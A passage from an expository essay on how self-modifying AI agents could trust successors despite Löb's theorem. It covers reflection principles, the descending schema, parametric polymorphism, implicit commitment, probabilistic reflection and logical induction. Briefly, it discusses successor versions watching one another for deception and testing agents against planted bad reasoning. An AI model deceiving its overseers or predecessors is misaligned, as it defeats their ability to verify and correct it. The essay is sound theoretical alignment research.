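The problem is easier if the successor leaves all the acting to its parent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement A, the machine can't infer A without checking the proof line by line, even though it knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the machine's own theory.

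Letting "PA proves A" license any action that A licenses would not fully fix this. The machine might prove "A, or PA proves A" without proving either half, and that sentence should license the action too, but the new rule doesn't cover it. Deleting every mention of provability can turn a true sentence into a false one. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves of that sentence leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the false axiom ¬Con(PA).

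Weaver instead adds a new word, *assertible*, for sentences that we have a perfect justification for asserting. One axiom is that if A, then A is assertible. The converse is not an axiom, and the theory doesn't assume that every sentence containing the new word either holds or fails. The resulting theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets the machine treat "A is assertible" as grounds for any action that A would justify. "A, or the theory proves A" now implies that A is assertible, so the machine can act.

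Löb's theorem does not apply, because the theory does not allow inferring A from "A is assertible". The agent's rule for acting allows that step instead, and whether the step is safe depends on the starting theory. Weaver proves that if the starting theory is sound, the new theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But if the starting theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the new theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

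This covers assistants, but a parent that hands over the machine to a successor must approve actions that rest on proofs it will never see. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two constructions for that case.

### The descending schema

Even if no theory can certify itself, perhaps each theory in an endless series could certify the next. Self-reference lets us define theories D₀, D₁, D₂, … together so that each D_n is PA plus uniform reflection for D_(n+1). A scheduler that reasons in D₀ could then take step 4 for a successor that reasons in D₁, and so on forever.

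Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "every D_n is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves I. Each D_n contains PA, so it proves that D_(n+1) is inconsistent. By reflection, D_n also proves that D_(n+1) is consistent, so D_n is itself inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument for every n, so PA proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, PA proves I, and since PA is sound, I is true.

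The *descending schema* avoids this by attaching a condition that holds for every n, although PA cannot prove that it always holds. Let Ok(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". The axioms that D_n adds to PA are now

Ok(n) → ∀x (Prov_D_(n+1)(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x))

for each formula φ. Assuming that ZF is consistent, PA can verify Ok(n) for any particular n by a finite check, so D_n still proves uniform reflection for D_(n+1). But PA can't prove ∀n Ok(n), which is Con(ZF), so the argument about I no longer goes through.

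To show that D₀ is consistent, we first reason in ZF. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The axioms that D_n adds are true because their condition fails, so D_n is sound. Because D_n is sound, the axioms of D_(n−1) are true, and so on back to D₀. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then D₀ is consistent". If D₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Łełyk and Walsh give this proof for a very similar series due to Albert Visser.

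Every theory in the chain also remains strong enough to be useful. D_n proves uniform reflection for D_(n+1), which contains PA, so D_n contains T₁. D_(n+1) contains T₁ for the same reason, so D_n also contains T₂. Repeating this argument shows that D_n contains every finite stage of the progression. Every scheduler in the chain can therefore prove that all the Goodstein jobs finish.

However, every D_n also proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZF) to each theory, all the conditions hold, and each enlarged theory proves that the next is consistent. (If D_(n+1) refuted Con(ZF), reflection would make Con(ZF) false, contrary to the added axiom.) The argument about I then shows that the enlarged theories are inconsistent, so each D_n refutes Con(ZF).

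The scheduler's store goal is safe because these theories are consistent. The completion goal is not safe, even for jobs that don't search for contradictions in ZF. Suppose job 3 takes one step, and scheduler number n, which reasons in D_n, can either start it or leave it to scheduler n + 1. It leaves the job if it soon finds a proof in D_n that the job will finish anyway, and otherwise starts it. It can prove in D_n that scheduler n + 1 will either start the job or have a proof in D_(n+1) that the job will finish anyway. D_n proves that D_(n+1) is sound, so the job finishes in either case. Every scheduler finds this proof, so none of them ever starts job 3. Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. D₀ remains consistent because its axioms cannot rule out that the postponing stops at a scheduler whose number codes a contradiction in ZF.

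### Counting down from an unknown number

The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, gives every agent the same theory. Add a constant κ to PA, and write Prov_κ for provability in the theory we are defining. For each formula φ(x, κ), the theory has the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (Prov_κ(⌜φ(x, κ)⌝) → φ(x, κ − 1))

So a proof about κ yields a truth about κ − 1, provided κ is not already 0.

The axioms are true of the ordinary numbers whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are true because their condition fails. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then everything the theory proves about κ is true of n. If κ is n + 1, then κ − 1 is n, so the axioms are true in that case too. Any theorem that doesn't mention κ is therefore true, and this theory does not prove that ZF is inconsistent.

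The scheduler applies the theory by using κ as the number of steps its goal covers. Let Safe(t, k) mean "no job corrupts the store in the k steps starting at step t". At step t, the scheduler takes only actions that it can prove will ensure Safe(t, κ). It may consider a successor that would take over at step t + 1 and follow the same rule. If κ is 0, there are no steps to protect. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof of Safe(t + 1, κ), from which the axiom lets the scheduler infer Safe(t + 1, κ − 1). The scheduler can check step t itself, and combining the two gives Safe(t, κ). It can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor by the same argument.

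The other two goals work similarly, because the axioms cover every formula. Each scheduler can handle one job and prove that the next κ jobs all finish, or that the next κ records all settle. It can't postpone job 3 forever, because the theory would then prove "job 3 finishes", a false statement that does not mention κ.

Since κ can be any number, we can conclude from a proof that the store is safe for κ steps that it is safe forever, but the scheduler can't. If the theory could infer "φ(n) for every n" whenever it proves φ(κ), it could prove its own consistency by taking φ to be 0 = 1. For the same reason, it can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that believed the theory. The scheduler's goal was to keep the store safe forever, but it now has to act on a substitute with an unknown time limit.

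Weaver calls both constructions "clever" but says "they have a nonstandard flavor", and offers a third with the same flavor. It uses infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent acts on a proof that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"), the second acts on a proof that it is assertible κ₂ times over, and so on. Each agent therefore requires at least one more level of assertibility than its successor, and it needs this extra level to approve the successor. Any proof uses only finitely many constants, so the axioms are consistent if the starting theory is. But the constants cannot all be ordinary natural numbers, because a decreasing sequence of natural numbers must end.

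Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar extended the work to higher-order logic, whose variables range over sets and functions as well as individual objects. In 2015 they implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, the theorem prover used to verify Milawa. They assumed a large cardinal, which is enough to construct a model of higher-order logic inside HOL4, and showed how to ensure that a sentence has the same meaning inside the model as outside. If the sentence is provable, it is true in the model and therefore true outside it. For agents that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and developed a relative of parametric polymorphism called *model polymorphism*. The added strength comes from assumptions that HOL4 does not prove.

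Dan Willard instead weakened arithmetic until Gödel's theorem no longer applied. His theories take subtraction and division as basic, and cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. They can prove their own consistency for certain restricted kinds of proof. Those that also cannot prove that every two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. But none proves its own full reflection principle, so a scheduler using one would give up much of its arithmetic and still be unable to take step 4 in general.

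### How far a chain can go

Weaver suspects that the strangeness of these constructions is unavoidable, and theorems about descending sequences of theories show that some of it is. Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an endless series of consistent theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it could, even if all the theories are sound extensions of PA. But PA can't prove, of any such series, that each theory proves the next one consistent. If it could, the argument about I would show that all the theories are inconsistent.

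Pakhomov and Walsh proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) that no such series exists for 2-consistency. Suppose a program lists theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, where U₀ is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists such a series". If we drop U₀ from the list, each remaining theory still proves that the next is 2-consistent. This is a Π2 sentence, since it has the form "for every n there is a proof such that …". Because U₀ is 2-consistent, it is consistent with this true sentence. U₀ also proves that U₁, now first on the list, is 2-consistent. So U₀ is consistent with DS, and therefore so is the weak arithmetic on which all these theories build. That weak arithmetic can carry out the whole argument, so the theory formed by adding DS to it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem that theory is inconsistent,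 so DS is false.

The argument fails for 1-consistency because a 1-consistent theory can contradict a true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh construct an infinite computable series of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the next one 1-consistent. They use a false assumption one level up from the one in the descending schema. Each of their theories proves that IΣ₂, a sound theory weaker than PA, proves some false sentence of the form "there is a y such that P(y)", where a computer can check P. This implies that PA is not 1-consistent, which is the same false axiom that implied that job 9's record settles. A scheduler with such a theory could therefore be wrong about its settling goal, though never about its completion goal.

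| Goal | What each theory must prove about the next | Is there an endless computable series? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store | consistency | yes, even with every theory sound |
| Completion | 1-consistency | yes |
| Settling | 2-consistency | no, if the first theory is 2-consistent |

Łełyk and Walsh's results imply that the series in the second row can extend PA, or any other sound theory. If each scheduler is a program that writes the next, the series of their theories is computable, so the table applies to it. A scheduler whose goal concerns settled records therefore can't start an infinite series of successors in which each is reliable about all Π3 sentences and proves that the next is too. Such a series can have any finite length. The theorem also doesn't settle whether each successor could be certified for one particular goal.

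Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether the last row changes if the series need not be computable. In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how the theories refer to one another. Suppose the formula defining the series picks out, at each place, a program that lists the axioms, and each theory must use that formula to refer to the next. Then even a computer that could look up answers to the halting problem could not produce such a series. If the formula can describe the axioms directly, a Π1 formula is enough to define one, but this doesn't help an agent that has to write its successor's program.

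Parametric polymorphism doesn't conflict with any of these theorems. All the agents share one theory, which does not prove its own 2-consistency or even its own consistency. It proves only that they hold if κ > 0. We can instead treat the possible values of κ as separate theories. With the added axiom κ ≥ 5, the theory proves that the version with κ ≥ 4 is sound, and that version proves the same about κ ≥ 3. This series stops at 0, wherever it starts. The schedulers can go on forever only because their shared theory doesn't fix the value of κ.

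It can also help a machine not to know its own program. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) recounts Timothy Carlson's proof that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful, and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which one. Alexander had shown that such a machine can know which program it is if it need not know that it is truthful, but it cannot know both. Löb's theorem concerns a theory that can refer to its own axioms through a particular program that lists them, so it does not apply to the first machine. A scheduler that builds its successor knows the program, so it cannot avoid the theorem in this way.

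Alexander also studies families of true theories that describe one another's programs. An order determines which theories state the truth of which others. Such families exist if the order has no infinite descent. They also exist for some orders with an infinite descent, but the proof gives no example. If the theories contain PA, Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem implies that no program could follow such a descent, so a line of schedulers could not either.

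### Whether the parent needs a proof

Perhaps an agent doesn't need to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and by Tarski's theorem no consistent theory like PA can define truth for its own sentences. A scheduler that acts on PA-proofs has therefore relied on the soundness of PA from the start, without a proof. It has just as much reason to rely on a successor's PA-proofs, which use the same axioms and rules. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that no such agent can prove its own reasoning sound, and a parent that demands a proof before delegating holds its successor to a standard the parent doesn't meet.

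The main reply is to ask how this reliance would affect what the agent does. If we add "PA is sound" as an axiom, the agent can trust a successor that reasons in PA, but not one that reasons in the agent's own enlarged theory, so the same obstacle arises for that theory. If we don't add it, we have to change the rule for acting, because the original rule requires a proof that the agent doesn't have. We could let the agent act on any valid PA-proof that the successor shows it. The agent could then use the successor as an assistant, but this rule would not let it hand over the machine to a successor whose proofs it will never see.

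An assistant may still be worth having, because checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding one. The parent could put a proof checker between the successor and the machine, and the successor could do the same with its own assistants. If PA is sound, nothing goes wrong with this arrangement.

We could also change the rule itself to let the scheduler hand over to any program that provably reasons in PA and follows the same rule. For the store goal, this is as safe as never handing over, since in both cases any action other than a handover requires a PA-proof. For the completion goal, the rule must also limit handovers, or the schedulers could keep replacing one another without ever starting job 3.

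The objection is right that an agent can sensibly accept an equally strong successor without proving it sound. But the agent can't derive permission to do so from its own rule. Its designer has to supply that permission, which covers only the theory the agent was already using. A scheduler that has always acted on PA-proofs has never relied on ZF, or even on PA + RFN(PA), so the argument gives it no reason to trust a successor that does.

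## What could justify a stronger theory when proof cannot

With RFN(PA), the scheduler could prove that every job in the Goodstein queue finishes, but by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove RFN(PA). Most mathematicians who understand this axiom believe it, so they must have a reason other than a proof in PA. Perhaps accepting PA already commits them to it. An agent might instead rely on a stronger system that proves the axiom, or give the axiom a high probability. Failing that, its designers might let it choose its own axioms because it has chosen well before.

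### What accepting PA commits one to

According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, accepting a theory's axioms commits someone to further statements in the theory's language that the axioms do not prove, such as the theory's consistency. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) takes this formulation from Walter Dean, a critic of the thesis. Feferman built his reflective closure on the same idea.

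The most familiar argument for it appeals to truth. If we accept PA's axioms, we take them to be true, and since logic preserves truth, we should also take every theorem to be true. Brauer objects that this argument needs a theory of truth. Someone who accepts that theory along with PA can prove the reflection principles, so the commitment is no longer implicit, and we have to ask why they accept the theory of truth.

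Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai do without the word "true" in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022). They make two assumptions about commitment:

- If a weak arithmetic can verify that two lists of axioms have the same theorems, then accepting either list carries the same commitments.
- If a theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all among its axioms, then accepting it commits one to ∀x φ(x).

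According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), neither assumption leads beyond PA by itself, but together they yield RFN(PA). Take any formula φ, and for all numbers n and p consider the sentence

if p codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)

PA proves each of these sentences. A computer can check whether p codes such a proof. If it does, PA proves φ(n), and if it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't. Adding all these sentences to PA's axioms therefore yields no new theorems, so by the first assumption the longer list carries the same commitments as PA. The theory with the longer list proves that, for every n and p, the corresponding sentence is one of its axioms. By the second assumption, we are then committed to the general statement that for all n and p, if p codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n). This is the axiom of RFN(PA) for φ.

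The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which takes us from a list of cases to a general statement. That step was not possible in PA for the Goodstein queue. Someone who accepts PA's axioms because they are true of the numbers will probably grant the assumption, but the scheduler has no such understanding.

The derivation also works for PA + ¬Con(PA), which contradicts its own reflection principle. Accepting that theory would therefore commit the scheduler to every sentence in its language. So being committed to a claim is not a reason to believe it, and Łełyk and Nicolai claim only that *justified* belief in the axioms carries over to the reflection principle.

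Brauer argues from certainty instead. If you have no mathematical reason to doubt a theory's axioms, then the axioms and everything that follows from them hold in every plausible scenario. A reason to doubt "if the theory proves A, then A" would require a plausible scenario in which the theory proves A but A fails, so there is no such reason.

Brauer requires you to accept the axioms under the same description used in "the theory proves". This excludes misleading descriptions of PA, such as the one that added "or x is '0 = 1' and some job corrupts the store". You would not accept PA under that description unless you already knew the store was safe.

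But models of PA + ¬Con(PA) look like the scenarios that the argument rules out. In these models, PA's axioms and the sentence "PA proves 0 = 1" are true, but 0 = 1 is false. We can dismiss them because their "proofs" of 0 = 1 are infinitely long, but PA's axioms do not exclude such proofs. The argument therefore relies on our understanding of "finite". It also establishes only local reflection, which is too weak to prove that all the Goodstein jobs finish.

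### Reasons for stopping at PA

Dean objects that some people have coherent reasons for accepting a theory that give them no reason to accept a stronger one. He calls such a theory *epistemically stable*. *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) sets out his two main examples.

William Tait holds that finitary mathematics coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, which is weaker than PA. Uniform reflection for even a small part of PRA yields all of PA's induction axioms. If accepting PRA committed someone to reflection, Tait's finitist would be committed to PA, which goes far beyond what finitary reasoning can justify.

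Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures a natural region of arithmetical truth, consisting of what we can see directly from our grasp of the numbers, and that truths PA cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem, depend on hidden ideas about infinite objects. RFN(PA) is equivalent to induction up to ε₀, so it lies outside that region too. A scheduler built by a follower of Isaacson could consistently act on every proof in PA and refuse RFN(PA). Nicolai and Piazza add the example of Edward Nelson, who doubted even that 2^x exists for every number x, and so accepted only much weaker theories.

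Their own reply divides the commitment into two parts. Anyone who accepts PA is committed to a "semantic core", which includes the claim that PA's axioms are true. Any further commitment depends on why the person accepts PA, so Feferman's reasons may lead to reflection principles while Isaacson's do not. This reconciles the thesis with Dean's examples, but the core does not help the scheduler with its jobs, because it adds no arithmetical theorems. Isaacson can accept the core for the same reason.

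Brauer replies that his version of the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, who can't recognize any description of the whole of PRA as a description of what the finitist accepts. This reply doesn't cover the scheduler, which has a program that lists PA's axioms. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's position refutes the fully general thesis, but he defends a slightly weaker version, which he thinks is enough to explain how people like us come to know reflection principles.

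Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that reflecting on a theory we accept can give us warranted belief in new principles without justifying them. The idea draws on Crispin Wright's notion of *entitlement*. In Brocci and Leigh's example, someone looking through a microscope may rely on their eyesight without first showing that it is reliable, because any attempt to show this would use assumptions that are no more secure. A scheduler that uses PA to investigate its jobs might be entitled to PA's soundness in the same way.

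Entitlement needs a limit, or it would extend to false theories too. One proposed limit is that a theory must at least be consistent with the claim that it is sound. PA + ¬Con(PA) fails this test. PA + ¬Con(ZF) passes it if ZF is consistent, so a scheduler that started from this false theory could have the same entitlement as one that started from PA.

Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds a range of arguments for the thesis inadequate, and suggests that a proof of soundness explains why a reflection principle is true instead of justifying our belief in it. That is a sensible account of what a logician gains from such a proof, but an agent that does not yet believe the principle still needs the justification.

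A person who believes PA because they understand the natural numbers has about equally good reasons to believe RFN(PA). A program that only runs a proof checker for PA has no such reasons. Its designers could build in a rule that adds uniform reflection, but they would be relying on their own judgement that PA is sound.

### A stronger checker outside the agent

The designers could instead place the agent inside a stronger system that determines which axioms the agent may add. Nada Amin's *climber* (2026) does this for a very simple logic. Its outer system is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every proof.

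The inner system starts with formulas built from letters, a contradiction ⊥, the arrow →, and a symbol prov. "prov A" is meant to express that the starting system proves A. There are three axiom schemas:

A → (B → A)

(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

⊥ → A

The system's only inference rule derives B from A and A → B. Adding a schema requires a *soundness certificate*, a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true. The schema enters the system only if Lean's kernel accepts the certificate. Amin proved in Lean that no system extended in this way proves a false formula.

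One demonstration adds Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true by ordinary truth tables. To show that the starting system does not prove it, Amin uses three truth values, bottom, middle and top. A → B is top if A's value is no higher than B's, and otherwise has B's value. Every theorem of the starting system is top whatever values its variables take. But if p is middle and q is bottom, then p → q is bottom, (p → q) → p is top, and Peirce's law is middle.

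The other demonstration adds the schema prov A → A. Its certificate is a Lean proof that the starting system is sound. When A is ⊥, the schema gives prov ⊥ → ⊥, which expresses that the starting system is consistent. Amin proves that the starting system could not derive this formula.

This resembles PA's inability to prove Con(PA), but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. The starting system has no axiom or rule about prov, so it places no more constraints on prov ⊥ than on an unrelated letter, and no sound system can prove that an arbitrary letter is false. The project calls the schema RFN, although in a language without "for all" it amounts to local reflection. Amin describes the whole as a "propositional, one-rung skeleton". Adding a second rung of reflection would require prov to refer to the extended system as well as the original one.

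A language model can propose the schemas. In each round, Anthropic's Claude writes a schema and a certificate, and if Lean rejects them, Claude sees the error message and tries once more. In a typical run, Lean admits three schemas: Peirce's law, ((A → ⊥) → A) → A, and double negation, ((A → ⊥) → ⊥) → A. Any one of them is enough to derive the other two. Once Lean admits the first, the system proves every tautology that doesn't contain prov, so no further sound schema without prov can make it stronger.

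A full version of this gate for arithmetic could give the scheduler the stronger theory it needs. Lean's logic is strong enough to define truth for arithmetical sentences and prove that PA is sound, so it could certify RFN(PA), then reflection for the resulting theory, and so on. Unlike Milawa's loop, which installs a new checker only if the checker proves nothing new, this gate would admit axioms with new consequences for the scheduler's jobs.

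Yet every theorem the scheduler gained would already be provable in Lean, because Lean would have proved each new axiom true. The designers could have let the scheduler reason in Lean from the start. The gate is useful because it lets the scheduler take suggestions from an unreliable source, such as a language model, without trusting it.

The scheduler does have to trust Lean. Lean's logic proves everything in RFN(PA) and much more, so anyone who doubts RFN(PA) has at least as much reason to doubt Lean. If the scheduler ever wanted to add the axiom that whatever Lean proves about its jobs is true, Lean could not prove that axiom, by Löb's theorem.

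### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities could give the axiom RFN(PA) a probability of 99%, instead of fully accepting or ignoring it, and run the Goodstein queue on that basis. It could also state how far it trusts itself in a form that avoids Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

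In the same year Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a probability function P that could describe itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents their principle. For every sentence A and all numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

So if the agent gives A a probability between 60% and 70%, it is certain that it does.

The hard case is a probabilistic version of the liar paradox. Let W be the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the agent gave W a probability of 29%, it would be certain that its probability for W was between 28% and 29.5%. It would then be certain that W was true, so its probability for W would be 100%. If it gave W 31%, it would be certain that W was false, so its probability would be 0%. The same reasoning rules out every value except 30%.

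The principle avoids a contradiction there because it covers only ranges, not exact values. The agent is certain that its probability for W lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and the same holds for any narrower range around 30%. But it assigns only a 30% chance to the value being slightly below 30%, which would make W true.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that for any consistent theory, some P satisfies the principle and assigns probability 1 to every axiom of the theory. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem and does not show how to compute P.

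The theorem applies to *any* consistent theory, including PA + ¬Con(PA). In that case, it gives an agent that is right about its own probabilities, to within any margin, but certain that job 7 will find a contradiction in PA. An agent's accuracy about its own beliefs is therefore no reason to prefer one new axiom over another.

The theorem adds one new word, P, but as a commenter on the post points out, it does not allow P in the original theory's axiom schemas. For PA, this means induction does not cover formulas containing P. When the added word was the one for truth, new theorems about the scheduler's jobs came from extending induction to formulas containing that word.

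### Learning to trust one's later beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a computable approach, *logical induction*, in 2016. A logical inductor gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1, which we can read as a probability, and revises its prices day by day as another program lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. Hypothetical traders buy and sell sentences at these prices, each following a strategy that a computer can carry out quickly. The inductor sets its prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

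Garrabrant and colleagues derived a form of self-trust from this one condition. In the long run, the inductor's current probability for A, given that its probability for A on some later day will be above 90%, is at least about 90%. It can therefore defer to its later probabilities without knowing what they will be or assuming that they will be accurate.

The later self's knowledge still comes from PA. If PA proves neither a sentence A nor its negation, the inductor's probability for A approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Con(PA) is one such sentence, so the probability that job 7 will run forever does not approach 1, however long the inductor runs. If an infinite list of axioms is computable and consistent with PA, the limiting probability that the first n axioms all hold stays above the same positive number for every n. RFN(PA) therefore keeps a positive probability, but so does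 the false axiom ¬Con(PA).

Nothing in the theory ensures that the true axiom gets the larger share. Demski notes that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", and PA's theorems do not settle which of the two axioms is true. An inductor given the theorems of PA + RFN(PA) would become confident of the right answer, but someone would first have to choose that theory for it.

New vocabulary is a further difficulty, because an inductor sets prices only for sentences in a language fixed at the start. Abram Demski has considered a market in which new stocks can appear, but he calls his ideas on this "still rather murky and speculative". His *Seeking Collaborators* explains why he gave up the approach based on Löb's theorem for one based on probability.

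### When an agent has no wish to rewrite itself

Demski has also studied when an agent that maximizes expected utility would leave its own design alone. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport proved a theorem about *updateless decision theory*. An agent that follows this theory considers each possible observation separately and chooses the response with the highest expected utility according to its original probabilities, without updating them on the observation.

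Suppose the scheduler is idle, and one of the things it could do with the time is rewrite itself so that it will reject new jobs whenever the queue is full. Their theorem shows that it won't strictly prefer this to its best ordinary action if five assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What it requires of the scheduler |
| --- | --- |
| Limited self-modification | Each rewrite fixes its response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a rewrite. |
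| Fine-grained fairness | It values a rewrite exactly as much as an action that looks the same from outside, on the supposition that it would give the fixed response anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | It expects to do at least as well by "whatever response belongs to the best combination" as by the best combination it can name. |
| Action coordination | It is certain that the best response to a full queue, considered alone, is also the response in the best combination with an ordinary action now. |
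| Knowledge of the decision procedure | It is certain that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility, though it need not know which response that is. |

The proof compares the rewrite with the best ordinary action:

1. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as its look-alike, on the supposition that the scheduler will reject new jobs when the queue is full.
2. This is at most the value of the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response to a full queue later.
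3. By faith in joint argmax, the best ordinary action is worth at least that much, on the supposition that the scheduler will later choose the response from the best combination.
4. By action coordination, this response is simply the one with the highest expected utility when considered alone.
5. The scheduler already knows that it will choose that response, so the supposition makes no difference. The best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as the rewrite.

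The scheduler doesn't have to predict what it will do when the queue is full, which improves on earlier results that assumed the agent judged its own policy well. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and his co-authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also has to reason about its own expectations, which may require something like the reflective P, which no one can compute.

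Later work relaxes some of this. *Tiling Without Omniscience* observes that if faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, the error passes through the proof unchanged, so the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. According to Demski's January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update*, a second paper drops the separate class of rewrites and treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

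None of these theorems covers the adoption of RFN(PA). Every step above uses the same probabilities and utility function, and the only change considered is a different response to one observation. A new axiom would change the probabilities, and a new word would add sentences that have no probability yet. The scheduler is also looking for a good reason to change itself, whereas the theorem gives conditions under which an agent has nothing to gain by doing so.

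### Trusting an agent to choose its own axioms

Christiano thinks a capable agent will not need a special reason to adopt a stronger theory. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers the worry that if designers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the omission could become permanent, because the first agent and every successor it approved would regard the pattern as a mistake. A scheduler that accepts only proofs in PA is in this position with RFN(PA).

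Christiano answers that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, in arithmetic as in physics. People trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have seen their own judgements turn out well, not because they have an axiom that they are trustworthy. They treat those judgements as evidence that other considerations can outweigh. Christiano expects a human-level reasoner to judge a proposed successor in the same way, by making an uncertain prediction about what will happen.

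Checking a theory's predictions can reveal that it is inconsistent, but every consistent theory containing PA is right about every finite computation. So no observation will ever refute PA + ¬Con(PA), even though that theory is wrong about job 7.

The two axioms do differ in how much they shorten proofs. With Con(PA), the scheduler can prove in a few lines that no PA-proof of up to a trillion symbols ends in a contradiction. ¬Con(PA) gives almost no help of this kind, because PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA), which lets us turn any proof of a Π1 sentence in PA + ¬Con(PA) into a PA-proof that is only moderately longer. An agent that kept the axioms that gave it correct predictions sooner would therefore have a reason to adopt Con(PA) but not its negation. Cheng defends human mathematicians' choices on partly similar grounds, including how much a theory can interpret and how successful it is in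 practice.

This support doesn't extend to all of RFN(PA). Consider the theory that consists of PA, every Π1 theorem of PA + RFN(PA), and the false axiom "PA is not 1-consistent". This theory is consistent. Otherwise, PA and some true Π1 sentences would prove that PA is 1-consistent, and therefore that every Goodstein job finishes, but PA can't prove that even with the help of true Π1 sentences. The new theory proves everything that PA + RFN(PA) proves about what will never happen, just as quickly, and these predictions are all correct. But it also contradicts the true completion goal for the queue of Goodstein sequences with every primitive recursive way of increasing the base.

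An agent that preferred simple axioms would still choose RFN(PA), because the rival is so contrived. People would probably choose the same way. But the choice would then rest on the preference for simplicity, and no prediction has tested whether that preference leads to true axioms.

Fallenstein's 2014 reply to Christiano, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, granted much of the argument. Suppose we have an agent that shares our values, reasons as well as we do, and has a design we understand. It could improve itself ten or twenty times, by about 30% each time, for a total gain of 13 or 190 times. Each version would watch the next one's reasoning for mistakes or plans to deceive. Fallenstein thought it plausible that the final version would still reason well and could then design a more reliable method for further improvement.

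The doubt was whether we could know that the first agent reasons well about problems it hasn't been tested on. Formal proof can give us that confidence in many areas. An agent might guess which algorithm a database should use, then prove that its program meets the specification. But we have no similar check on the kind of reasoning that invents a new axiom, and Fallenstein had expected AI systems to avoid such reasoning in critical decisions.

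Yudkowsky suggested in conversation that it might be enough for the agent to prove fifty interesting theorems that leading mathematicians judged correct and insightful. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't test how an agent copes when its model of the world turns out to be wrong. Christiano replied in a comment that making good predictions about the world already requires coping with such errors, and that he saw no special role for formal proofs.

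Fallenstein proposed a wider set of tests, including whether the agent could move from PA to PA + Con(PA), handle small-scale changes of ontology, and recognize bad patterns of reasoning that the testers had planted in its memory. The agent would also need some way to withdraw conclusions reached by a method it later rejected. Even if it did as well on the tests as a very smart person, it might be less robust than that person, because evolution selected people, like other animals, for coping with unfamiliar conditions.

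An agent could easily pass the test of moving from PA to PA + Con(PA) for the wrong reason. It would pass if it always added the claim that its theory is consistent, but doing so from PA + ¬Con(PA) would lead it to a contradiction. The testers would therefore have to include false theories and see whether the agent refuses to extend them. This works only where they know which theories are false, and they often don't know this for proposed axioms about very large infinite sets. An earlier version of the agent that watches its successor adopt such an axiom may never see a mistake, because no finite computation will contradict an axiom that is false but consistent.

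## Carrying a utility function into a new model of the world

Suppose the scheduler adopts the model of its machine that has threads of work instead of jobs. Before it can plan anything, it has to find out what "every job finishes" means in the new model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. People have such crises too. One example, from the online forum LessWrong, is a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out a new set of preferences.

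The scheduler's goals are sentences, which are true or false. Work on ontological crises mostly uses *utility functions* instead. A utility function gives each state of the world a number, which is higher for better states. De Blanc's agent has a utility function U on the states of its old model, O₀, but has come to believe a new model, O₁. U gives no numbers to the states of O₁, so the agent can't yet tell which of them it wants.

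### A map from new states to old ones

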